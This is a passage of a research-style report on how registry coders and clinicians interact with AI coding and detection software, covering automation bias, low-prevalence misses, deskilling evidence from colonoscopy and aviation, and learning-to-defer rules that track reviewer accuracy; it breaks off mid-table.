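The software's guess can also appear after the reviewer has answered. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with software that draws a red box around suspicious areas of a mammogram. In each condition, university students who had learned to recognise a few cancers viewed 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The box marked 60 of the cancers correctly, appeared in the wrong place on 20 and was missing from the other 20. It also appeared on a quarter of the normal mammograms.

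In one experiment, 20 students saw the boxes together with the mammogram in one condition. In the other, they gave an answer first, then always saw the boxes and answered again. They missed fewer cancers when they answered first, especially when the box was in the wrong place, without raising more false alarms. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* reviews similar findings and concludes that wrong cues do more harm when they appear from the start.

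The second look has to be compulsory. In Kunar's other experiment, students could choose whether to see the boxes after answering, and they chose to see them on only 34% of mammograms. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, although their false alarm rate was lower, at 17% rather than 30%. They were about as likely to skip the boxes when a cancer was present as when it was not, so they were not good at judging when they needed help.

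A reasonable objection to answering first is that people may put less effort into an answer they expect software to correct. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people examined less of each image on the first pass if they knew the software's marks would follow. A registry could counter this by recording and scoring first answers, and telling reviewers that it does so.

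An easier option is to warn reviewers about the software's mistakes. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports, as its title indicates, that the way people are told about such mistakes can help them detect cancer. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions did not prevent automation bias, so a line in a manual saying that all the candidate codes may be wrong is unlikely to be enough.

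### Trials with medical coders

Looking for tumours as a student is very different from reading text as a registrar. A few trials have given professional coders suggested codes, and all of them showed the suggestions from the start.

Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, tested Easy-ICD, a tool that offered five to seven ICD-10 codes for each hospital note, on 15 Norwegian and Swedish coders. Each coder coded ten long notes and ten short ones, using the tool for one set and not the other. In Taiwan, *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* compared eight coders' work with and without automatic suggestions. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, ran a much larger trial for 13 weeks in the normal work of a Taiwanese hospital. Ten certified coders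 handled 10,688 discharge summaries, either by hand or with suggestions from one of three models.

| Trial | Effect of suggestions on time | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chomutare and colleagues, long notes | 46% less | 62% to 67%, not significant |
| Chomutare and colleagues, short notes | No clear change | 60% to 70%, not significant |
| *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* | No clear change | Median F1 from 0.832 to 0.922 |
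| Dai, Li and colleagues | Less with all three models | No comparison of coders' accuracy in the results |

The 46% time saving on long notes in the Scandinavian trial is less certain than it looks, because it compares two different groups of coders. The notes were in Swedish. Five of the six coders who had the tool for the long notes were Swedish, while six of the nine who worked without it were Norwegian. Some of the saving may therefore reflect how quickly people read their own language. On the short notes the groups swapped conditions, and the mostly Norwegian group was slightly slower even with the tool. The accuracy figures are also imprecise. On long notes, they are compatible with anything from an 11-point loss to a 20-point gain.

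The individual results from the eight Taiwanese coders are more informative than the medians. The weakest coder improved from 0.652 to 0.892 and another from 0.766 to 0.978, while the best coder fell from 0.980 to 0.951. Chance alone would produce part of this pattern, since people with unusually low scores tend to do better the next time. But it also fits the idea that suggestions bring weaker coders closer to the software's level and do little for the strongest. A registry that relies on its best coders to catch the software's errors has the least to gain from showing them suggestions first.

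In the hospital trial, coding speed was a poor guide to the quality of the suggestions. Coders saved the most time with the model PubMedGPT-2, whose F1 on the trial's records was 0.53. They saved less with BioMistral, which scored 0.75, and still saved some with an older network that scored 0.22. Those scores treat the coders' final codes as the correct answers. A model therefore got credit for any suggestion that coders simply accepted, so the scores may be too high.

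Dai, Li and colleagues say that accuracy held up, but the outcomes they tested were time and satisfaction. Coders used AI on 37% of summaries in the first month and 91% in the last. This suggests that the tool was convenient, but it also means that by the last month the hospital's coders were coding few summaries unaided.

None of the three trials reports how coders did when the suggestions were wrong, which is the figure a registry most needs. Chomutare and colleagues logged whether each coder accepted, changed or ignored the suggestions, so their data might contain an answer. Coders can improve on average and still do worse when the suggestions are wrong. In Michigan, the average over all predictions would have been much better than the 50% in the table, because the model was right on about nine in ten of the other predictions.

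### Highlighted evidence and coding rules

A screen can help a reviewer without proposing a code, for example by highlighting relevant passages. SEER's screen already marks keywords, and some models can also mark the words that most influenced a particular code. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny et al., 2025) compared such highlights with the evidence that professional coders had marked in 61 hospital discharge summaries. In roughly 80% of cases, the best model's highlights included at least one word the coders had marked. When a model highlighted very few words, it was more likely to have the code wrong, so a screen could warn the reviewer in those cases.

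A highlight can overlap with the right evidence and still mislead. If the software marks only "adenocarcinoma" in "favors adenocarcinoma", it leaves out the word that determines the code, and Ben would look first at the support for 8140. Neutral highlighting, which marks every tumour type and every term on the manual's list of ambiguous words, would be safer because it doesn't steer him toward a particular code.

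Beckh and colleagues did not test whether highlights help coders. The hospital trial in Taiwan provides little evidence on this question. Coders rated the older network, the model that highlighted key terms, less favourably than BioMistral, but it also produced far worse codes, which could explain the lower ratings.

Another way to help reviewers is to explain the rule and let them choose the code. Seth and colleagues built CRISS, a chatbot for cancer registrars, who can ask it how to code a tumour when the pathologist "favors" a diagnosis. It searches the coding manuals, quotes its sources and is supposed to identify any missing facts that the answer depends on. Anna needs this kind of help, and it might teach her the rule again.

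Models that could search the manuals averaged between 0.56 and 0.62, depending on the difficulty of the question, on a scale of how well their answers were grounded in sources. Models using ordinary web search averaged 0.26 to 0.29. But other language models did much of the scoring, and the tests did not measure whether registrars coded more accurately. A fluent explanation with a citation could also be very persuasive even when it is wrong.

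Carla's problem was that her screen showed only the pathology report. Dai, Chen and colleagues built a lung cancer system for a hospital in Taiwan. It arranges a patient's pathology and imaging reports along a timeline and marks the passages that matter for the registry. Patients there have several pathology reports and dozens of imaging reports, so finding the relevant one is a large part of the job. The system also shows predicted codes, but a registry could keep the timeline and hide the codes until the reviewer has chosen their own.

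### When errors are rare

Even a well-designed screen may not help a reviewer who rarely encounters an error, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Kunar summarises the best-known experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. The table applies its miss rates to a reviewer checking 1,000 codes.

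| Share of codes that are wrong | Share of targets people missed | Wrong codes in 1,000 | Wrong codes the reviewer would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

As the software improves, the reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors, but fewer errors get through in total. Better software is therefore still preferable, but the low-prevalence effect is a reason not to assume that review removes nearly all the remaining errors. If software is 97% accurate, these figures suggest that a reviewer would miss between 16% and 30% of its mistakes.

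The effect also occurs among specialists. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so those seven were visible to someone who expected them. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, but it would be odd if radiologists tried harder in an experiment than with what they took to be real patients.

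People may miss more because they can no longer tell a target from a non-target, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. The *sensitivity index*, d′, separates the two. For someone checking codes it is

d′ = z(share of wrong codes flagged) − z(share of correct codes flagged)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A reviewer who flags 84% of wrong codes and 16% of correct ones has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. Another who flags 69% and 7% also has a d′ of about 2. The second reviewer is equally good at telling right from wrong but more reluctant to object.

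In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people miss more targets when targets are rare mostly because they become much more reluctant to report them. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. Professionals did not clearly differ from novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the published average is probably too high.

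This reluctance is partly sensible. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 codes, of which 30 are wrong, and corrects 75% of the errors, or about 23. If the reviewer also changes 2% of the 970 correct codes, introducing about 19 new errors, the review improves the data by only about four codes. If the reviewer changes more than about 2.3% of the correct codes, the review makes the data worse. A registry that urges reviewers to object more often should therefore send those objections to a second person before changing any codes.

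It is uncertain how far the effect applies to coding, because checking a code means reading and applying a rule, which is not much like searching an image. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every trial whether they were right, and they describe studies of face matching and road hazards in which the effect appeared only with such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more things as targets. Reviewers rarely hear at once whether a code was right, so they may be less affected than people in the laboratory studies. Yet the radiologists in the clinic missed 30%, and they didn't get immediate feedback on most scans either.

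The low-prevalence effect should be weaker in the queue of reports that the software could not code, where reviewers will often see errors if the top histology candidate is wrong about one time in four. It should be strongest for someone checking the codes to which the software assigned the highest confidence. Planting known errors would raise the share of wrong codes that this reviewer sees, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* studies a similar remedy.

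### A screen for coding and a screen for auditing

When reviewers code the reports that the software leaves to them, the evidence favours showing them empty fields first and the software's candidates only after they have answered. The screen should open with the full record, neutral highlighting and access to the rules. Once the reviewer has entered all five codes, it should show the candidates only for fields where the software's top candidate differs from the reviewer's code, and ask for a final answer. No trial has tested this design on registrars. It rests mainly on results from Kunar's students and the Michigan clinicians, so a registry should try it with some of its reviewers before adopting it for all.

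The extra step takes little time. Suppose a report takes seven and a half minutes, the reviewer and the software disagree on 30% of reports, and each disagreement takes another minute. The average rises to 7.8 minutes, and a reviewer's weekly output falls from 320 reports to about 308. The larger loss is the time that suggestions might have saved if reviewers had seen them from the start. Judging by the short notes in the Scandinavian trial, suggestions may save almost no time on short pathology reports, but on long hospital records they could save nearly half the coding time, which few hospitals would give up.

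A hospital could compromise by having the software highlight relevant passages at the start but withhold its codes. After the coder finishes, the software could list diagnoses the coder may have missed. This uses the software where people are weakest, since omissions are a large part of the problem in hospital coding. If a hospital shows codes from the start, it should withhold them for a random share of records so that it can compare the two groups.

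Auditors should recode reports blind, with no candidates on the screen and no message about whether the software deferred. Time matters less in an audit because it covers hundreds of reports rather than hundreds of thousands. Adding a second independent reader is a better use of effort than trying to make one reader more alert. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve on having two people read each scan. SEER could make its quality-control sample blind simply by removing the candidates from the screen for those reports.

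A registry should save each reviewer's first answer as well as the final one, whatever coding screen it chooses. The first answers show how often reviewers are right before they see a suggestion, and the changes show how often a suggestion led them to correct an error or make one. On deferred reports, the first answers don't quite measure unaided accuracy, because reviewers know that the software was unsure and the cases are harder than average. But they take almost no effort to collect, and a registry that repeats the measurement on similar reports each year would have some warning if its reviewers were getting worse.

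## Do experts lose skill when software does the routine work?

A registry may be able to tell from reviewers' first answers that they are getting worse, but not whether software is the cause. To find out, it would also have to test a comparable group that never used the software. Neither the registry audits nor the trials of suggested codes included such a group. Researchers in medicine have come closer to making this comparison, especially in colonoscopy.

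### A fall in unaided colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the video while the doctor watches.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre to give the doctors time to get used to the software, then compared colonoscopies done without it in roughly the three months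 before and the three months after it was introduced.

The detection rate in these unaided procedures fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, though its true size could be small (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change, but they are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a modest loss.

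### Did the doctors change, or their patients?

Every doctor in the study got the software, so anything else that changed that winter could also have caused the fall. Poland's colonoscopy screening programme, for example, stopped on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take other patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software to 1,382 after it. These new patients may have differed from the earlier ones, though the doctors were not necessarily busier, since they had stopped screening. The researchers did not know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases, and they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

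The patients in the second period were younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but this explains little of the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. At those rates, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by six points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The second group also had more men, who have more adenomas. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

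With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is more than the 22.4% without it but less than the 28.4% before it was introduced. The study's data fit two explanations. The doctors may have got worse, with the software making up about half of the loss, or the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find.

Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using such software makes doctors worse at working without it, many trials have overstated its benefit, because they compared it with doctors who had already lost skill by using it. A registry could make the same mistake by testing code suggestions on staff who had relied on them for a year.

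Even if the loss was real, forgetting is an unlikely cause. The doctors did 795 unaided colonoscopies in the first period and 648 in the second, not counting those among the second period's first 100 at each centre. That is plenty of practice, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The researchers suspect that doctors who are used to the software's help become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on. A registrar with the same problem would still know every rule but might not read each report to the end.

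Two Israeli gastroenterologists, Levartovsky and Kopylov, wrote a letter to the journal drawing a similar conclusion from the eye-movement experiment. They worried that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. Three of the study's authors called it "hypothesis-generating" in a reply printed with a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), and asked for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

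There is much more concern about skill loss than evidence of it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reported a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to medical AI in only one study, the Polish one.

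### Later studies that found no loss

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and found no significant change in unaided detection between the first and last phases. They counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

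A Japanese hospital put adenoma-detection software in half of its examination rooms and tracked detection in both halves for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that detection did not decline in the rooms without the software. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at finding them in those rooms, and the others showed no significant change.

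| Study | Doctors | When researchers measured unaided detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | While the same doctors used AI on other patients | 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After the doctors gave up AI | 28.3% to 27.2%, not significant |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | After the doctors gave up AI | 31.9% to 36.3%, not significant |
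| *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* | 53, no novices | While the same hospital used AI on other patients | No decline over three years |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results are compatible if the loss of skill is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Each Norwegian doctor also aimed to do at least 100 unaided colonoscopies in the last phase, so anyone who had lost skill could have regained it while being measured.

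The Japanese result counts against this explanation, since that hospital was also using the software throughout. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. The hospital also did not assign patients at random, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The researchers instead matched 2,356 examinations with the software to 2,356 similar ones without it.

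The Norwegian results are consistent with a modest lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors. The confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, but it just excludes a fall as large in relative terms as the Polish estimate. Together, the three studies make a large, lasting loss unlikely in doctors who keep doing some of the work unaided. A smaller loss, or one that lasts only while people are using the software, remains possible.

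### Pilots and recent practice

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors, and they do far less of the routine work by hand. Gan and Gan summarise three studies of what happens to their skills. In simulator tests, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their manual control better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a hand-flown precision approach. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school did.

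If the same holds for coding, the number of reports a registrar has coded unaided in recent months predicts current skill better than years of service do. But the link with recent practice is observational, since nobody assigned the pilots to fly more or less by hand, and better pilots may choose to fly by hand more often.

Arthur and colleagues' 1998 meta-analysis, also summarised by Gan and Gan, likewise found that skills decay when people stop using them. They decay faster when the task is cognitive or depends on accuracy than when it is physical. A later review by Vlasblom and colleagues found that skill retention in safety-critical jobs depends on initial training, task complexity, and practice or refreshers.

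### What kind of skill is coding?

Coding is cognitive and depends on accuracy, so Arthur and colleagues' findings imply that it is one of the skills that fade faster. Casner and colleagues' result suggests that a registrar who has lost skill might still move through the screens and enter codes as quickly as ever, but no longer notice that "favors adenocarcinoma" calls for a different rule from "adenocarcinoma".

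Yet coders have an advantage over pilots and endoscopists, because the report stays on the screen and the manual is within reach. A coder who has forgotten what a rule says can look it up in a minute. Forgetting that the rule exists is more serious, because the coder would then read the word "favors" and see no reason to open the manual.

Studies of disuse are also mostly about people who stop doing a task. Most registrars will keep coding every day, but they may stop applying particular rules. If the software coded every report that contained ambiguous terms, Anna could code thousands of other reports in a year without needing the rule about those terms.

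Reviewers lose practice with the rules for the types of report that the software codes with high confidence, whether or not it codes them correctly. This matters little as long as the software is right. But if an update made it code ambiguous terms incorrectly with high confidence, the auditors who had to find the errors would not have applied the rule for those terms for a long time.

Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, asked how far findings from cockpits and control rooms apply to office work. They reviewed 52 papers, all from the journal *Human Factors*, and listed skill decay and loss of knowledge about the process among the long-term effects of automation. They warned that most of this research deals with physical control tasks, often in emergencies, and does not transfer directly to an office. They did not measure skill decay in office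 workers.

Direct measurements of coders would be better evidence than any of these comparisons. The trials of suggested codes don't show how well coders work without the suggestions after a year of using them. Hospitals have long had earlier forms of computer-assisted coding, and some may have the answer in their internal audits.

Until someone publishes such figures, a registry can learn from the other fields what to watch for, but not how large the loss will be. The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth in relative terms, but using that number in a registry's plans would be a mistake. Finding a polyp on moving video depends on constant attention, which can lapse within weeks, while knowing coding rules depends more on memory. Nobody in the colonoscopy studies went long enough without practice to test how well memory holds up.

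### Skills that never form

The Polish doctors and the airline pilots already had the skills they risked losing, but a trainee who starts work beside an automated coder may never acquire the skill of coding. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on medical training, distinguishes deskilling from *never-skilling*, which is failing to acquire a competence, and *mis-skilling*, which is acquiring a flawed one that looks genuine. A trainee who learned from the software's output that "favors adenocarcinoma" always means 8140 would be mis-skilled, and would probably be harder to correct than one who didn't know how to code the phrase.

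The evidence that software can interfere with learning is stronger than the evidence that it erodes skills people already have, because researchers can randomise who gets help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with software developers learning an unfamiliar Python library. On average, developers with AI help scored lower on a quiz about the library. Those who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug the code scored far lower.

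The developers chose how to use the AI, so the difference between the two styles may partly reflect the kind of people who chose each one. Those who asked for explanations may have been keener learners anyway. Gan and Gan note that the experiment studied how people form a skill and did not estimate how skills deteriorate over the long term.

A school mathematics trial, also described by Yao, tested two versions of ChatGPT. Students with the ordinary version got 48% higher grades on practice problems but 17% lower grades on an exam taken without it. Students with a version that gave hints also did better in practice, and they did no worse on the exam. For trainee coders, a list of candidate codes is more like the ordinary version, and a tool that explains the rules is more like the one with hints. Trainees also still practice choosing codes if they have to enter an answer before the screen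 shows any candidates.

Yao's own study suggests that the average effect outside experiments may be small. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he relied on indirect signs, such as solving more problems at the first attempt with less debugging. Among users who did not appear in two elite contests that ban AI, those whose signs of AI use were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, a difference of roughly 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear link among the elite contestants. Their contests had qualifying rounds without AI, which may have selected people who used it to learn.

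One colonoscopy study found that training with AI helped. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with polyp-detecting software and three who had trained without it. Over each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer per examination, possibly because they had learned to look more carefully after frequent alerts from the software.

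This result is less certain than the 6,000 patients make it look, because the comparison is between two groups of three people. If individual doctors' rates typically lie five points from the average, two random groups of three would differ by 5.3 points or more about one time in five. Still, the result is a reminder that people can learn from software's help. The software pointed to things the trainees might have missed, but they still had to do the whole examination themselves. A trainee coder who gets a finished code has much less left to do.

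### Trainee coders without easy reports

Automated coding can interfere with training even if trainees never see the software's output, because it changes which reports are left for them to code. Suppose that 80 of every 100 reports are easy and 20 are hard. The first row of the table assumes no software. In the next two rows, the software codes 20% of the hard reports, and its share of the easy ones rises from 35% to 95%.

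| Share of all reports the software codes | Easy reports left per 100 | Hard reports left per 100 | Reports the registry must receive before a trainee can code 200 easy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 20 | 250 |
| 32% | 52 | 16 | about 385 |
| 80% | 4 | 16 | 5,000 |

At 32% coverage, the level Hanson reported for 2024, three-quarters of the remaining reports are still easy, and a trainee would hardly notice the change. At 80%, only one in five is easy. The number of hard reports doesn't change, so a registry that looked only at its difficult cases would see no problem. These proportions are invented, but the pattern holds whenever coverage rises mainly through easy reports.

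A trainee who has coded hundreds of plain adenocarcinomas will probably stop at the word "favors" because it is unusual. A trainee who sees it in every third report may treat it as standard wording, or may start to doubt clear reports. Easy reports are also safer for trainees to make mistakes on, because a supervisor can correct the mistakes quickly and nobody disputes the answer.

Surgeons have already faced a version of this problem. When hospitals introduced surgical robots, the expert at the console could do most of the operation alone and needed trainees less. According to Yao's summary of Beane's research, the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found other ways to learn on their own. Trainee coders are better placed because a registry can give them as many easy reports as they need from its archive. But they no longer code those reports as part of the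 job, so someone has to choose the reports, check the answers and set aside paid time for practice.

### The case that coders gain skill

The opposite prediction is that software frees coders from repetitive work and makes them better at the rest. Van de Sande and colleagues call this *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give more attention to the other parts. An endoscopist might watch less for polyps and take more care to examine every fold of the bowel. They consider this harmless unless the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or wrong.

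Some of the best evidence for this view comes from text-based work that is closer to coding than colonoscopy is. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly than in the comparison group. The researchers read this as AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others. In a call centre studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, agents who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it, but this doesn't show whether their answers were as good.

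Not all office work shows the same benefit. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, also cited by Yao, recruiters with a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving.

At current levels of automation, the case that reviewers at registries will keep their skill is fairly strong. The number of reports has been growing, so reviewers may be coding as many as before, with a larger share of difficult ones. An experienced registrar could well get better at handling ambiguous terms and conflicting documents.

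But the gain depends on feedback, and reviewers rarely find out whether their codes were right. The hard reports are also the ones experts disagree on. A reviewer who settles 50 doubtful histologies a week without feedback may become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate.

A registry's averages could also rise when no one had improved. The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors seemed to improve from a detection rate of 31.9% to 36.3% after using AI, but three of those with lower rates did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. If all seven had kept their original rates, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. A coding department that shrinks, as the Mayo Clinic's did, will probably keep some of its best people, so its average accuracy could rise even if everyone who stayed had got worse. To know whether coders are gaining or losing skill, a registry has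 to test the same individuals each time.

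## What happens when skill and deferral affect each other?

A registry that tests the same reviewers every year will eventually find that some reviewers' accuracy has changed. If their error rate has risen from 4% to 10%, a deferral threshold based on the old figure is out of date. The registry can update the threshold with the new figure, and several methods published in 2026 do something like this automatically. These methods do well in simulations, but they only react to changes in a reviewer's accuracy, and in a registry the deferral rule may also be causing those changes.

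### Rules that track the reviewer

Tiredness is the most familiar reason for an expert's accuracy to change. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the usual 50. Their simulated expert's accuracy rises over the first few cases, peaks, and then declines along an S-shaped curve. Each case the system hands over moves the expert one step along this curve, while cases it keeps have no effect. The expert starts each session fresh, as if after a night's sleep.

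The deferral rule takes as input the case and the number of cases the expert has already handled. It learns by trial and error which cases to send to the expert, whose energy is limited, while keeping the expert's share of the work between a lower and an upper limit. Zhang and colleagues measured its average accuracy over all levels of coverage. It scored 74.0 on photographs of 100 kinds of object, against 71.0 for the best earlier method, and led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on three other image sets. Its lead was 0.8 points when the expert stayed accurate throughout and 5.0 points when the expert tired quickly.

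Mou and colleagues let accuracy vary over time without assuming a particular curve. They take Mozannar and Sontag's rule and add a time, t. The system should defer when

Pₜ(mₜ = y | x) ≥ the highest value of P(y = k | x) over all codes k

where mₜ is the code the reviewer would give at time t and the other symbols keep their meaning. Only the left side depends on time, because a report is no harder at four in the afternoon than at nine in the morning. One version of the method learns a separate deferral setting for each position in a working session. Another also uses the expert's record on the cases it has recently handed over.

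In one test, the simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three real people who had labelled small photographs. For a person whose accuracy dropped sharply partway through, the combined system was right in 93.7% of cases, compared with 90.4% under a rule that ignored time. The researchers also replayed 200 actual answers from each person and found similar gains, though one was too small to distinguish from chance.

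The chest X-ray test used the pattern of a radiologist's fatigue over a working week, taken from a fatigue study and exaggerated to make differences between the methods visible. The chance that the system ranked an X-ray with a given finding above one without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84. In the photograph test, most of the benefit came from learning how the expert's performance usually changed during a session. Withholding all feedback on the expert's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. Learning a usual pattern works for fatigue, which repeats every day, but a reviewer who loses a skill over five years does so only once, so the system would have no earlier example to learn from.

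The third method needs no such history. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns as cases arrive and chooses among experts who come and go. It gets feedback only on whether the answer it used was right, so it has to try alternatives now and then. Under certain assumptions, its total shortfall against the best fixed strategy grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases, so the shortfall per case halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold. In a test on 100,000 news stories, the system still mostly chose experts who were right, even as the topics that three simulated experts knew gradually changed.

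A registry could not copy the way this system experiments. On a small share of cases (about 3% by the end of the news test), the system picks at random from all the possible answers and all the available experts. That is tolerable with four news topics, but with 599 histology codes, nearly every experiment would enter a random code in a patient's record. A registry would have to experiment only by sending randomly chosen reports to reviewers.

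The table shows what makes the expert change in each paper.

| Method | What changes the expert's accuracy | Effect of sending the expert fewer cases |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Cases handled since the session began | Less fatigue later in the session |
| Mou and colleagues | Position in the sequence of cases | None |
| Dang and colleagues | A schedule that the system's choices cannot alter | None |

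None of these papers models an expert who gets worse from having too little to do. One of the curves that Mou and colleagues tested represents improvement with practice, but it rises at the same pace even if the system sends the expert no cases. Dang and colleagues allow an expert's accuracy to change in almost any way over time, provided that the change doesn't depend on which cases the system sends. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover an expert who loses skill because the system sends too few cases.

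### Tired or out of practice

A deferral rule that tracks accuracy sends fewer cases to a reviewer who is getting worse, so the software takes cases the reviewer might have got wrong. The lighter load also helps a tired reviewer by giving them a rest, but it leaves a reviewer who is out of practice with even less practice.

In the earlier worked case, the software codes a report alone if its chance of error is at most 0.06. If the reviewers' error rate rises from 4% to 10%, that threshold rises to 0.12. A report on which the software has a 9% chance of error used to go to a reviewer, with an expected loss of 0.06. Now the software codes it, with an expected loss of 0.09, because a reviewer's would be 0.12. This is the better choice given the reviewers' current skill, but the expected loss is higher than when they were in practice, and they have one fewer report to practise on.

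Whether this becomes a spiral depends on how many reports move to the software as reviewers make more errors, and how much reviewers' error rate rises as they lose reports. Suppose each extra percentage point of reviewer error moves two more reports in every 100 to the software, and losing ten reports in every 100 adds one point to the error rate. The rise from 4% to 10% then moves 12 reports, which adds 1.2 points, which moves another 2.4 reports, and so on in ever smaller steps until the error rate settles at 11.5%. If losing ten reports added five points instead, each step would be as large as the one before, and the process would continue until reviewers had no reports left.

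All these numbers are invented. A registry could calculate the first quantity by counting the reports in its own validation data that fall between one threshold and the next. Nobody has measured the second for medical coders, so it is unknown whether the feedback between skill and deferral in a real registry would level off or keep growing.

The error rate can also rise when reviewers' skill has not changed. In the earlier example of trainee coders, 32% coverage left reviewers 52 easy reports and 16 hard ones out of every 100, and 80% coverage left them 4 easy and 16 hard. Suppose reviewers get 2% of easy reports wrong and 12% of hard ones. Their overall error rate is 4.4% at the lower coverage and 10% at the higher one. A registry that put the new average into its rule would double its line from about 0.06 to 0.12, even though reviewers were as accurate as before on each kind of report.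 It should use a separate error rate for each kind, as learning to defer does when it has enough data.

Reviewers may also stop trying as hard, which Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, distinguishes from losing skill. As software becomes more reliable, each check catches fewer errors, so checking seems less worthwhile, and people may do less of it even though they still have the skill. Giving them more responsibility or rewarding them for checking might restore the effort, but someone who has forgotten a rule needs practice or retraining. Reviewers who stop checking may eventually lose the skill as well.

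| Why the error rate rises | What a registry would probably see | Effect of sending fewer reports |
|---|---|---|
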